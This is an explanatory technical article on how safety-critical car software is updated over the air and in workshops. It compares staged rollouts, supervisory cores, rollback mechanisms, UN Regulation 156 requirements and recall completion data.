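# Staged rollout and supervisory cores for safety-critical vehicle software updates

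## Vehicle software, its updates and two ways to limit their risk

Software controls most of what a modern car does, including how hard it brakes, how much torque its motor delivers and whether it holds its lane. Manufacturers keep changing that software after the sale. Workshops used to install nearly all of these changes, but many manufacturers now also send them wirelessly to cars parked at home, as over-the-air updates. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) cites BMW's figure of more than 10 million vehicles updated this way. These updates can reach a whole fleet within weeks without anybody driving to a dealer, so a faulty update can spread as fast as a correction.

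Two safeguards limit the harm from a faulty update. In a staged rollout, the manufacturer releases an update to successively larger groups of vehicles and decides after each group whether to continue, pause or reverse it. A supervisory core is a small, separately verified part of the car that checks the commands of the complex driving software and can override them. How much each safeguard helps depends on where in the car the software runs and how the update goes wrong.

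### Control units

A control unit (often called an ECU, for electronic control unit) is a small computer that runs the software for one or a few functions. One controls the brakes, another the drivetrain, another the front camera, and they exchange messages over a network inside the car. Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022) report in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* that the number of units in a car grew from about 20 to over 150 in twenty years. Different suppliers often develop them. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025) point out in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* that the units also depend on one another's timing and message formats, often in undocumented ways.

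The number of control units is falling again in the newest designs. BMW's latest electric cars have four central computers. *Four Superbrains for the Neue Klasse* (Hanson, 2025) lists one each for driving dynamics, automated driving, infotainment, and basic functions such as locks and lighting. Smaller controllers serve the zones of the car's body. S&P Global counts 17 control units in Rivian's first-generation R1 and seven in its successor, against more than 60 in comparable electric cars.

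Fewer units should mean fewer combinations of versions to keep in step, but each unit then carries more. On some central computers, emergency braking and lane keeping share hardware with infotainment, and *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) lists interference between them as a safety problem. An update to the music player is then no longer obviously harmless. (BMW gives infotainment a computer of its own.)

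### Which functions are safety-critical

A function is safety-critical if its failure can injure someone. Carmakers grade how critical with ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems cause. Engineers picture a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade three things:

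- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E1 to E4, for how likely a car is to be in that situation;
- controllability, from C1 to C3, for how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), in effect by adding them up. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which carries no integrity level.

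Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied the method for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, using 201 driving situations. If the system loses control of the car's forward motion while the driver is braking hard at medium speed in heavy traffic, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which give level D. A malfunction that keeps stability control from helping during a high-speed evasive manoeuvre can be just as deadly, but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres (E2), so the level is B. Each hazard is assigned the highest level it receives in any situation.

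The analysts graded both insufficient braking and unintended braking D, the highest level. A safeguard that works by applying the brakes can therefore cause a hazard of that level itself. The grades are partly a matter of judgement, and the analysts never agreed on how controllable a car is when it accelerates by itself.

A high level is hard to meet. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for patching control units while they run, describes what ASIL D required of its code: predictable timing, no recursion, memory fixed in advance, and every path through the program open to inspection. Certification also covers the whole chain from sensor to mechanical linkage, not just the code. Software of a few thousand lines can plausibly meet these requirements. It is harder to see how a large neural network that recognises pedestrians could, since conventional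 methods of formal verification don't work on it, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*. This difference between small programs and large networks is much of the case for a supervisory core.

### Assistance and automated driving

The driving system is the software that perceives the road and plans the vehicle's motion. It may assist a driver or replace one, and the industry marks the boundary with the SAE levels, a scale from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, the car has driver support features. According to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person behind the wheel is driving whenever these features are on, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise them constantly. At Levels 3 to 5, the features are automated driving, and the person in the driver's seat is not driving while they are engaged, though at Level 3 that person must take over when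 prompted.

The scale classifies features by who drives, so a low level doesn't mean that a feature can do little harm. Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, among what SAE Update (2022) calls "warnings and momentary assistance", yet it can brake a car hard on a motorway. From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's task under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

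The distinction determines whether anyone is there to catch a mistake in an update. A supervising driver can correct a lane-keeping function that has begun to drift, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to correct itself. Even a supervising driver cannot be relied on to correct every fault. Becker and colleagues rated unintended braking ASIL D, which requires the worst grade on all three scales, so they judged that in the worst case it would be difficult or impossible for a competent driver to control.

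### What an update can change, and why tests do not settle its safety

An update may replace the code that controls the brakes or the drivetrain. In the driving system, it may replace the neural network that perceives the road, the detailed map, the sensor calibration or the policy for choosing manoeuvres. Often it has to replace several of these at once, because a planner written for a new map, for example, can go wrong on the old one. Bhattacharjee and Shi recount that Waymo found in 2025 that its robotaxis could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, and that its remedy for more than 1,200 cars combined a software patch with a new map.

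Before release, developers run automated checks on the code, replay recorded sensor data through it, test it in many simulated traffic scenes and run it in real cars without letting it control them. These tests find many faults but leave three sources of doubt.

One is the variety of cars. Bombarda and colleagues, several of whom work at General Motors, simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicle models on 22 stretches of road. They ran 224 of the possible combinations, which took 59 hours. All 224 met the requirements, which were at least 20 metres to the car ahead and at most one metre from the lane centre. They then made five trial updates, one at a time, and reran the relevant tests.

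| Trial update | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the true road curvature | 7 of 91 |

These updates were deliberately crude, and no manufacturer would ship them, so the failure counts don't show how often real updates fail. The number of tests that still passed is telling. Lane keeping passed 84 of 91 simulations even with nine tenths of the curvature signal gone.

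The researchers also tried a shortcut, testing only one of the seven cars on each road, the one that had come closest to failing before the update. This saved up to 30% of the time. For the update that shortened the planning horizon, however, it missed 17 of the 25 failures, because the chosen car passed on roads where others failed. A pass in one car model is therefore poor evidence about another, at least when the update changes how the controller behaves and not just how strongly it acts.

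Combinations of software versions make this worse, because owners may decline some updates and install others. Five updates to just two functions allow 11 new combinations, and each would need its own 59 hours.

Interactions between control units are a second source of doubt. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new pedestrian-recognition network that changes the timing of its messages to the planner, which then picks a different path even though its own software is unchanged. In their study of the brakes, Becker and colleagues listed 722 possible causes of unsafe brake commands, of which 51 were software errors and 162 were hazardous interactions with other components in the vehicle. These are causes that analysts could conceive of, not weighted by how often they occur. The study covered braking requests that are corrupted on their way to the brake unit, but not requests that were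 already wrong when another system sent them. A brake unit can satisfy its ASIL D requirements and still carry out a wrong request from the driving system.

Rare road situations can also cause failures when all of the car's hardware and software works as designed. For example, a camera network may fail to recognise an overturned lorry because its training data included too few of them. ISO 26262 does not cover such failures because its scope excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft revision in ballot since October 2026, also excludes nominal performance.

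A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. An example is a perception network that has become slightly worse at detecting cyclists at dusk, whereas a brake controller that crashes after an update falls under ISO 26262. Functional insufficiencies are much harder to find before release than crashes, since simulation contains only the situations that a person or program put in.

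### Three ways an update can fail

An update may fail to install, though this is usually easy to notice. Most control units keep their program in flash memory, which the installer must erase before writing the new version. If the power fails in between, the unit may have no working program, and the car may not drive. Keeping a second copy of the software in separate memory reduces the danger, but Liu and colleagues note that such schemes either leave some risk or make the hardware considerably more expensive.

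An update that installs perfectly and then behaves wrongly is more dangerous, because the car reports success. A Jeep update in 2025 made vehicles lose drive power, for example. Corrections can be wrong as well: AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, from a tracker with links to a consultancy, counts 232 software recalls in the United States that year, of which 31 needed rework. (A recall is a formal campaign to correct a safety defect, and may consist of nothing more than a software update.)

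The remaining failure, which gets the least attention, is that some cars never receive a correct update because they are parked in underground garages without reception or their owners decline it. Wireless updates also cannot reach every control unit, especially those deep in the vehicle, and the owner has to visit a workshop to have these updated. AutoSoftToday's *Automotive Software Recalls 2025 Trends* (2025) reports that the completion rate for the software recalls of 2024 was 59.8% partway through the following year. The final rate is probably higher, since owners were still bringing cars in; NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* waits for eight quarters of reports. Still, for some time about four in ten of the affected vehicles were on the road with a defect for which a remedy existed or was on its way.

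### What each safeguard limits

A staged rollout limits how many vehicles a faulty update reaches. The manufacturer sends the update first to a small cohort, checks the data from those cars for problems such as unexpected braking or computer restarts, and compares them with cars still on the old version. If a fleet has 500,000 cars and the first cohort is 1% of them, a fault caught at this stage affects 5,000 cars. The method works for any kind of software, including software for the brakes and drivetrain, and even for faults that nobody foresaw. But it does not protect the people in those 5,000 cars, and a fault that appears only in rare situations may stay hidden until every car has the update.

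A supervisory core limits what faulty driving software can do in any one car. It sits between the driving system and the brakes, in what engineers call the Simplex architecture. When the driving system proposes a command, the core checks whether the car could still be kept safe after carrying it out. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over, for example by braking to a stop. Because the core stays the same when the driving system changes, it protects cars in every cohort from the first minute after an update. But it can't repair the damage if an update breaks the brake control it relies on, and it can't brake for an obstacle that its own sensors miss.

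A staged rollout delays correct updates, so cars in later cohorts keep the old defect until their turn comes. A supervisory core does not supply the missing update. When a fix is urgent, the manufacturer must weigh the known defect against the risk that the new version contains another. With better tests and a better first cohort, it needs less time to decide.

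## How an update is installed over the air or in a workshop

Suppose a manufacturer wants automatic emergency braking to react sooner to cyclists. The change needs new software in the control units for the front camera and the brakes, and each new version works properly only with the other. The car can receive the software over the air, by radio, or through a technician's cable in a workshop. Many of the steps are the same either way, but during an over-the-air update there may be nobody near the car to notice if something goes wrong.

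### Building and signing the package

Developers compile the new code into one image per control unit, which is the exact block of data that the unit will hold in its memory. They calculate a hash of each image, a short number that would almost certainly come out differently if a single bit changed, and sign it with a secret key. With the matching public key, the car can check that the image comes from the manufacturer and has arrived undamaged. (It can't check whether the software brakes well. The signature on a bad update is as valid as the signature on a good one.)

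If a single key signed everything, whoever stole it could send any software to any car. Uptane, an open standard for protecting vehicle updates, therefore splits the signing into four roles. The Targets role signs the hash and size of each image. Snapshot signs a list of the images that were current at the same time, which makes it harder for an attacker to mix old images with new ones. Timestamp signs a notice of whether anything is new. Root distributes the public keys for all four roles and revokes them if necessary.

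Uptane also keeps two separate repositories, as the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes. The image repository lists every available update for every control unit, and its keys stay offline so that an intruder on the network can't reach them. The director repository chooses which updates go on which units of a particular car. Its keys are online because it has to answer cars individually, which makes them easier to steal. A car installs an image only if the director's instructions match what the image repository has signed. An intruder who controls only the director cannot get forged software into a car, but might still send a genuine image that is incompatible with the car's other software.

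The protection is weaker for small control units that can check only one signature. The car's main update computer does the full set of checks for them, but according to Uptane's *Best Practices*, these units do not process the Root role's data, so they have no truly secure way to reject a stolen key.

### Matching the package to the car

Cars that left the factory identical may differ a few years later. One may have had its camera replaced with a newer hardware revision, while another may have missed the last two updates. Before an installation, each control unit reports its hardware and software versions to the main update computer, which signs the combined list and sends it to the manufacturer. In the cyclist example, the server would not send the package to a car whose brake unit is too old to process the new camera's messages.

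UN Regulation 156 makes this matching a legal duty in the countries that apply it. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021) requires the manufacturer to have a process to identify which other systems depend on the one it is updating. Before issuing the update, the manufacturer must also compare it with the last known configuration of each target vehicle. That configuration can be out of date if an independent garage has recently changed a part, so it makes sense for the car to compare versions again just before installing the update.

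### Download, installation and self-check

The download can run in the background over several drives because it does not touch the software in use. Some manufacturers send only the differences between the old image and the new one. This makes the download smaller, but the car can rebuild the new image only if it has the exact old version the developers assumed.

Once the package is complete and its signatures are valid, the car checks the preconditions for installation. Typically it must be parked with the parking brake on and have enough battery charge. The owner sees a message and usually picks a time, often overnight.

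Installation writes the new images into the control units' memory, and activation restarts the units with the new software. Each unit then checks its own memory against the hash, tests its electronics and confirms that it can exchange messages with neighbouring units. The camera, for example, checks that the brake unit answers in the expected format. Finally, the car sends the manufacturer its new list of software versions and any error codes, and the manufacturer's database marks the update as done.

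A self-check in a garage can detect a corrupted image, a unit that keeps restarting, or a partner unit still on the old version. It can't test whether the updated car brakes properly for cyclists, because the car doesn't encounter any there.

### Two copies and the way back

Many control units can store two complete copies of their software, an arrangement known as A/B storage. While the unit runs copy A, the car writes the new version as copy B, so a power cut during writing damages only the copy not in use. The car then changes a small marker in memory, and at the next start the bootloader (the tiny program that runs first) loads B instead of A. If B repeatedly fails to start or fails its self-check, the bootloader goes back to A.

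If an installation fails on a unit that stores only one copy of its software, recovery requires an intact bootloader and a usable image stored on another computer in the car.

The bootloader can return to copy A automatically if the new software doesn't start. But software that starts normally and then brakes too late for cyclists passes all the bootloader's checks, so someone at the manufacturer has to notice the problem and order a rollback to the earlier version. The car must then be parked again, with enough power and reception. By that time, another update may have overwritten the old copy.

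Rollback becomes harder when several units have to change together. A well-designed installer works in two phases. First, every unit writes the new version into its spare slot and reports that it is ready. The main computer commands them to switch only after all have reported. If a unit fails in the first phase, the others keep running the old version, but if one fails after the switch, all the others have to roll back with it. Single-copy units don't fit this scheme because they have to overwrite the old version before they can be ready.

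Even a small failure rate per unit can affect many cars in a large fleet. Suppose an update spans five units and each installs correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. In a fleet of 500,000 cars, about 2,500 would have at least one unit whose update failed. Without a working group rollback, these cars could be left with a mixture of versions that nobody tested.

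Stored data can also complicate a return to the old version. A new version may convert the camera's alignment values or the battery's ageing record into a new format when it first starts. The old program remains in slot A but can no longer read the data. Developers can keep a backup of the old data until they trust the new version, but restoring it loses anything the car has recorded since the conversion. Alternatively, they can delay the conversion by one release, so that the previous version already understands both formats. That requires planning a release ahead and doesn't help with an urgent fix.

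Returning to an old version is also difficult because control units often reject software with a lower version number, to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known security flaw. The manufacturer has to sign the old code again under a higher number before the units will accept it. Given these obstacles, it can be easier to send a corrected newer version, but someone has to write and test the correction first, and the cars keep the faulty version in the meantime.

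### What UN Regulation 156 requires of the car

The regulation turns parts of this sequence into requirements on any vehicle type that accepts updates over the air. In the English text, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, the main ones are:

- After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.
- An update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it, including the power for a possible recovery.
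- If installing while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it prevents the car from being driven during the installation. The driver must also be unable to use functions that would affect safety or disturb the update.
- Before the installation, the car's user must be able to learn the purpose of the update, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions may be unavailable meanwhile. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether it worked.

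The regulation defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk after a failure. A car that cannot be driven would plausibly qualify, so a manufacturer can meet the first requirement without A/B storage. This protects other road users but not an owner who has to get to hospital.

The requirement also covers only updates that fail or stop halfway. These paragraphs do not require the car to be able to restore the previous software if an update installs correctly but makes the brakes worse.

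It also applies only to over-the-air updates. For an update by cable, the regulation requires protection against forged and invalid software but leaves recovery to the technician. Users must be able to find out about an update beforehand, but the regulation does not require their agreement. Its definition of "vehicle user" includes owners, drivers, fleet managers' employees and authorised technicians.

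Approval authorities or their technical services test a sample vehicle to check that the manufacturer has built in the measures it documented. This tests the update mechanism, and a car can pass years before developers write a faulty update. These provisions date from the regulation's original 2021 text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the Interpretation Document for UN R156* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to align the regulation's non-mandatory guidance with a later series of amendments.

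### When a skilled person has to be there

Some updates require a skilled or complex action to complete them. The UNECE regulation gives the example of recalibrating a sensor after programming, which for a camera may mean measuring its exact direction again. The regulation allows such an update to proceed over the air only when a person with the necessary skill is present or in control of the process.

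The rule does not limit such updates to workshops. A technician with the right equipment could do the work in the owner's driveway, and the words "in control" seem to allow remote supervision. The regulation's definitions do not cover who counts as skilled.

The rule applies only if the manufacturer decides that skilled work is necessary. Many cameras can refine their own alignment from lane markings while the car drives. If the engineers judge that this is accurate enough after the cyclist update, the update goes out like any other. If they are wrong, many cars will drive with slightly misaligned cameras, even though their update reports all show success.

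A camera that points just one degree to the side misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by about 0.9 metres (50 × tan 1°). It misplaces an object 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, roughly half the width of a typical lane. A cyclist on the edge of the road can then appear to be in the car's path, or a cyclist in the car's path can appear to be on the edge of the road.

### The workshop route

In a workshop, the technician connects a power supply to keep the battery charged and a diagnostic tool, usually through the standard socket near the steering wheel. The tool identifies the car and reads the stored fault codes and the software versions in every control unit. Without this first reading, an existing fault can be mistaken for a result of the update. The technician then programs the units, recalibrates sensors where the instructions call for it, clears the old fault codes and reads the car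 again.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since June 2026, governs independent garages' access to vehicle programming in the EU. Programming must work with non-proprietary hardware that follows published standards, but for jobs that involve software updates, carmakers have until June 2028 to give independent toolmakers the software or information they need. Carmakers may require the tool to stay connected to their server throughout the programming, so even an update by cable can fail because of a bad internet connection.

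The Commission's rules allow the carmaker to require a detailed record of each programming job. This record includes the layout of the car's network, the hardware and software versions of all control units at the start, the result of every routine the tool ran, and a final health check. For a calibration without reprogramming, the record consists only of the operations, the values used and the times. Carmakers may look up the records of an individual job only for certain purposes, such as a warranty claim, suspected misuse or a security incident. The records should be useful for reconstructing what happened to one car, but they are not set up as a data stream for monitoring a fleet.

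Recalibration can be static or dynamic, and some cars need both. In a static calibration, the technician places printed targets at measured positions in front of the car, on a level floor, and the tool compares where the camera sees them with where they are. In a dynamic calibration, the technician drives on a road with clear markings until the system has aligned itself. The Commission requires carmakers to publish the information needed to calibrate assistance systems, because otherwise an independent garage could program a camera but not calibrate it.

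In principle, a functional test follows. The technician may operate the brakes through the tool while the car stands still, then take the car for a short drive and check for warning lights, pulling to one side or an odd pedal feel. At sign-off, the technician records the work and the manufacturer marks the car as remedied.

Actual jobs can be much shorter than this. Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025), the dealer bulletin for a brake software recall, lists one operation, the software update, with 0.3 hours of labour. A car whose settings menu already shows the corrected version or a later one needs no work. The bulletin's repair list includes no calibration or road test. That may be reasonable for this fix, but it makes "repaired by a dealer" weak evidence that anyone tested the brakes.

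### Reach, speed and cost

| | Over the air | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Cars with reception whose owners accept, and only the units that the car can program itself | Practically every unit, but only in cars whose owners come |
| Speed | Days to weeks for most of a fleet | Months, depending on letters, appointments and staff |
| Cost per car | Data transfer and server capacity | Labour, a place in the workshop and the owner's time |
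| Possible checks | Versions, hashes, self-tests, later driving data | The same readings, plus sensor alignment and a technician's test |

Workshop labour adds up even when each update is quick. Volvo's recall covered 13,455 cars in the United States and Canada, and updating all of them in workshops at 0.3 hours each would take about 4,000 hours. Volvo offered the same correction over the air. At the same rate, a workshop recall of a million cars would take 300,000 hours of labour, not counting the owners' journeys.

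It is harder to compare how many vehicles each route reaches, because the official American figures do not separate the two. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that 61% of the vehicles recalled by major manufacturers between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report. The rate was lowest for 2015 recalls, at 52%, and highest for 2022 recalls, at 69%. These figures mostly reflect workshop repairs. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that most recalls still require a visit to a dealer and that federal law doesn't oblige individual owners to have the work done.

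NHTSA data show much higher recall completion rates for newer cars. In recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest vehicle was at most three years old, the rate was 84%, perhaps because these cars still go to dealers for warranty service. When owners heard within 60 days of the manufacturer's report to the regulator that a remedy was available, about 80% of vehicles received it, compared with roughly 50% when it took more than a year. Over-the-air delivery removes the wait for parts and appointments, but owners must still wait for the software to be written.

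Tesla fixes most of its recalled cars remotely, so its completion rates are the best available hint about those of remote recalls in general. Carscoops puts the remote share at 99.2% for 2024, presumably counting vehicles and not campaigns. In NHTSA's list of recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025, Tesla's five largest, of 29,000 to 1.1 million cars each, had completion rates from 96.5% to 99.7%. Its seven smaller recalls had rates from 69.4% to 88.7%.

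The list doesn't record whether each remedy was installed over the air or in a workshop, so it can't directly show how the two compare within a single company. NHTSA also warns against comparing recalls with one another, because parts shortages and the age of the cars affect the rates. Tesla's cars are fairly new, and new cars have high rates anyway. Still, an advantage from remote installation is the most likely explanation for most of the gap between the large recalls and the industry's 61%. The recall with a 96.5% rate left up to about 12,700 of its 362,758 cars without the remedy after two years.

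Other manufacturers have been slower to use over-the-air updates. Stellantis carried out 72 recalls in 2024 and, according to Carscoops, fixed only one of them over the air, while Ford's recalls sent the owners of 4.8 million vehicles to dealers. NHTSA's criteria for classing a recall as high-risk include an over-the-air remedy, the involvement of air bags and a total of more than 150,000 vehicles.

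A recall can have a high completion rate and still leave the defect unfixed. AutoSoftToday describes a Volvo recall of 413,151 vehicles for faulty reversing-camera software. The recall was 92.56% complete when Volvo had to replace it with a second one that used different software. The completion count went back to zero, and every car already repaired needed another visit to a dealer.

### What a workshop check finds and what it misses

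Workshop checks are good at finding cars that differ from what the manufacturer intended. Reading the software versions reveals a control unit with the wrong software, including one that kept its old version when the units it works with were updated. A failed installation shows up as a fault code or as a unit that doesn't respond. The calibration targets reveal a camera or radar that points the wrong way, which the car may not be able to detect by itself. A technician can also see a cracked windscreen in front of the camera or a bent radar bracket.

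Periodic inspections, the roadworthiness tests that many countries require every year or two, could repeat the version check for cars that rarely visit a dealer. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to give the authorities access to their records of approved software and target vehicles, and names periodic inspection as one possible use. A car must also let a standard tool read its software identification number through the diagnostic socket, or its software versions if it stores no such number. But the regulation does not require inspectors to compare the car's software with the records. Two cars with the same identification number can also have different software, because the number has to change only when an update affects the vehicle's approval.

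None of these checks finds a software flaw that appears only in rare driving conditions. If the cyclist update makes the camera unit misidentify a cyclist who has the low sun behind them, the car will still have the correct version installed, a correctly aimed camera and no fault codes. Every workshop will pass it because it matches the manufacturer's specification.

A longer road test hardly helps. Suppose the flaw appears once in 100,000 kilometres on average. A technician who drives 10 kilometres has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. If workshops updated 5,000 cars and drove each one 10 kilometres, there would be a 39% chance that at least one technician saw the flaw, and that technician would probably take it for a fault in that one car. The cars' owners, each driving 40 kilometres a day, would together cover the same 50,000 kilometres in six hours.

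## How a staged rollout works and what it can detect

A staged rollout sends new software to a small group of customers first and expands the group only while data from their cars stay within limits the manufacturer set beforehand. Customers' driving can reveal faults that no workshop check would find, and starting with a small group limits how many customers are exposed to them.

Web companies have long released software this way and call it a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to warn of gas. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper about updating machine-learning systems, describes the method as standard practice, but notes that the research behind it concerns software that companies judge by user engagement or system metrics. A large website can collect plenty of this data in an hour, but a car's worst failures are rare, so a small cohort may drive for weeks without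 having one.

### From test cars to the whole fleet

For the cyclist-braking update, in a fleet of 500,000 cars, the stages might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

1. About 100 internal cars, which engineers and other employees drive for a week.
2. A first cohort of 1,000 customers' cars, for a week.
3. Another 10,000 cars for a week, then another 50,000 for a week.
4. The remaining 439,000 cars.

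Internal cars can carry extra recording equipment, and their drivers know what has changed and whom to call. These cars are good for finding obvious faults, such as a camera unit that restarts every morning. But they tend to be new and well maintained, and most drive near the company's sites.

Later stages can expand the conditions in which the software is active, as well as the number of cars that have it. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend turning on a new driving model gradually, by city, weather or time of day. The car then has the new software but uses it only in the conditions the manufacturer has enabled so far.

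Releasing an update to every car at once is less work, but it puts more people at risk and makes the data harder to interpret. In *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, a trade-magazine article, Sanghi (2026), an engineer who has worked on several automated vehicles, describes how one defect can produce a dozen different symptoms across a varied fleet, so the first week is spent arguing about whether the problem is real. The account rests on experience and gives no failure counts, but the mechanism is plausible.

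The manufacturer also has to know which cars were eligible, which installed the update and what happened to each one afterwards. Cars that stop reporting need special attention because a car whose main computer no longer starts sends no fault codes. A team that looks only at incoming data will think the cohort is healthy even if some cars have failed this way.

### Choosing the cohorts

A cohort should resemble the fleet in everything that could change how the update behaves. A random sample of 1,000 cars includes the common variants in about the right proportions but very few of the rare ones. Suppose 2% of the fleet has an older front camera. The sample would contain about 20 of these cars, which would cover 140 hours in a week if each were driven for an hour a day. A fault that affects only these cars, on average once per 500 hours of driving, would have a 24% chance of appearing that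 week, compared with 94% if the cohort contained 200 of them (the formula is given below). It therefore makes sense to set a minimum number of cars for each hardware variant, and to correct for the overrepresentation of rare variants when estimating the fault rate across the whole fleet.

Mechanical differences between cars matter too. The seven simulated cars in the study by Bombarda and colleagues weighed between 1,055 and 2,062 kg, and their maximum deceleration ranged from 6.0 to 11.6 metres per second squared. Differences this large affect when a controller needs to start braking. Cohorts should also include cars updating from each older software version still in common use, because some owners skip updates.

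Climate is harder to cover. Low sun, snow on the radar and ice under the tyres all affect emergency braking, and an update released in June will not be tested on ice in most of Europe until winter, however large the cohort. If the manufacturer sells cars in places where it is already winter, it can add some of those to the cohort, or it can look at the data again in December. The way vehicles are used also matters. A delivery van that passes hundreds of cyclists a day tests this update far better than a car used for commuting on a motorway.

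Volunteers are the easiest people to recruit for a first cohort, but they are an unrepresentative sample. They are likely to have newer cars and good reception at home, and to read the release notes. They may notice small oddities that others would miss, but they may also tolerate them.

Choosing careful drivers has a better justification, since they are more likely to cope if the software fails, but it also weakens the test. Someone who slows down early near cyclists seldom triggers emergency braking. If careful drivers get into the relevant situation half as often as the average driver, 7,000 hours of their driving provide only as much exposure to it as 3,500 average hours. They may also brake before the fault can appear, in which case the log will record only the driver's braking.

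*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a clean record in one setting should raise confidence in safety in another. Its numerical example starts with 80% confidence in an automated vehicle's safety, which rises to 84.4% after 200 traffic scenarios without a failure in the new setting. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise it only to about 90%, and more of them would add very little. The new setting in this example is the easier one, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. Expanding a rollout from careful volunteers to all drivers moves it from an easier setting to a harder one, so the earlier record should raise confidence even less.

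To judge what the update has changed, engineers need cars that still run the old version. If they only compare this week with last week, they can't separate the effect of the software from that of rain or school holidays. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend automatic monitors that compare updated and non-updated vehicles at the same time. This comparison can still be misleading, because owners who accept an update on the first evening probably differ from those who put it off. Engineers can make it fairer by first asking owners to agree to the update, then picking at random which of the willing owners' cars get it this week and which get it later.

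### Gates and stop rules

Sanghi defines a gate as a combination of signals, limits and an observation window. All the signals must stay within their limits for the whole window before the next cohort gets the update. Some signals show whether the installation worked, including how many cars retried and how many recovered from a failed attempt. Others show how the cars behave afterwards. The limits below are invented, but the signals are typical.

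| Signal | Example of a limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Installation success | 99.5% of cars that start the update finish it | Software that installs well and drives badly |
| Restarts of a control unit | No more than in cars on the old version | Wrong decisions by a unit that keeps running |
| Processing delay | 95% of camera images take less than 80 ms | Wrong results that arrive on time |
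| Fault codes | No new code in more than 1 car in 1,000 | Faults for which the car has no self-test |
| Hard braking | Within 20% of the rate on the old version | A rise in one situation that a fall in another cancels out |
| Complaints | An engineer reviews every report of needless braking within a day | Whatever drivers don't notice or don't report |

Processing delay matters more than it may seem to, because new perception software can give correct answers and still leave little time to spare before its deadlines. Sanghi gives the example of a gate on the P95 cycle time, the time within which 95% of processing cycles finish. On some hardware the new software begins to miss its deadlines, and the camera drops out occasionally, seemingly at random across the fleet. Driver-assistance features often switch themselves off when a signal is late, so the owner finds a feature sometimes unavailable,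 and the fault log may show nothing serious.

Hard braking is closer to what people care about but more difficult to interpret. The cyclist update is supposed to make the car brake earlier, so some increase is the purpose of the update. Engineers have to look at recordings to see whether there was a cyclist. Braking that should have happened and didn't is worse still, because the car has no event to record. The trace it leaves, if any, is a driver who brakes suddenly or a collision. The gate should therefore count sudden braking by drivers as well as by the car. (In cars with a supervisory core, the core's interventions are another candidate.)

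The manufacturer should also decide beforehand what happens when a signal goes over its limit. A single severe event, such as full braking on an empty motorway, can be enough to trigger the planned response. For events that also happen with the old software, the limit has to be a count.

Suppose needless braking occurs once per 1,000 hours with the old version. In 7,000 hours the cohort should have about seven cases, but chance will often produce five or ten. If the rule is to pause the rollout at 13 or more cases, it will stop a harmless update in about 3% of rollouts and miss an update that doubles the rate in 36%. A lower limit would catch more bad updates but also stop more good ones.

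False alarms also add up across signals. A gate with 20 independent signals, each with that 3% chance of a false alarm, would stop 46% of harmless updates. Engineers who see that many false alarms will start to override them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats the window length and rollback margin as settings to test by experiment rather than adopt as "folklore". A manufacturer could test them by replaying data from its past releases and checking which settings would have caught the known faults.

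### Who may pause or reverse a release

Sanghi argues that a company must decide before the rollout starts who can pause, resume or roll back a release, or it will have to decide during an incident. Pausing does little harm and is easy to undo, so it makes sense to let monitoring software or any engineer on duty do it. More senior people should decide whether to resume a release or roll it back, because either step can put more cars at risk. Sanghi also recommends logging each decision to continue or stop, with the figures behind it, so that auditors can review it later.

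With customers' cars, a pause only stops further deliveries, and cars that already have the update keep driving with it. The manufacturer can ask owners to stop driving but can't make them. It can also switch a feature off remotely, if the engineers built in a way to do that, or offer a rollback once the car is parked and has reception.

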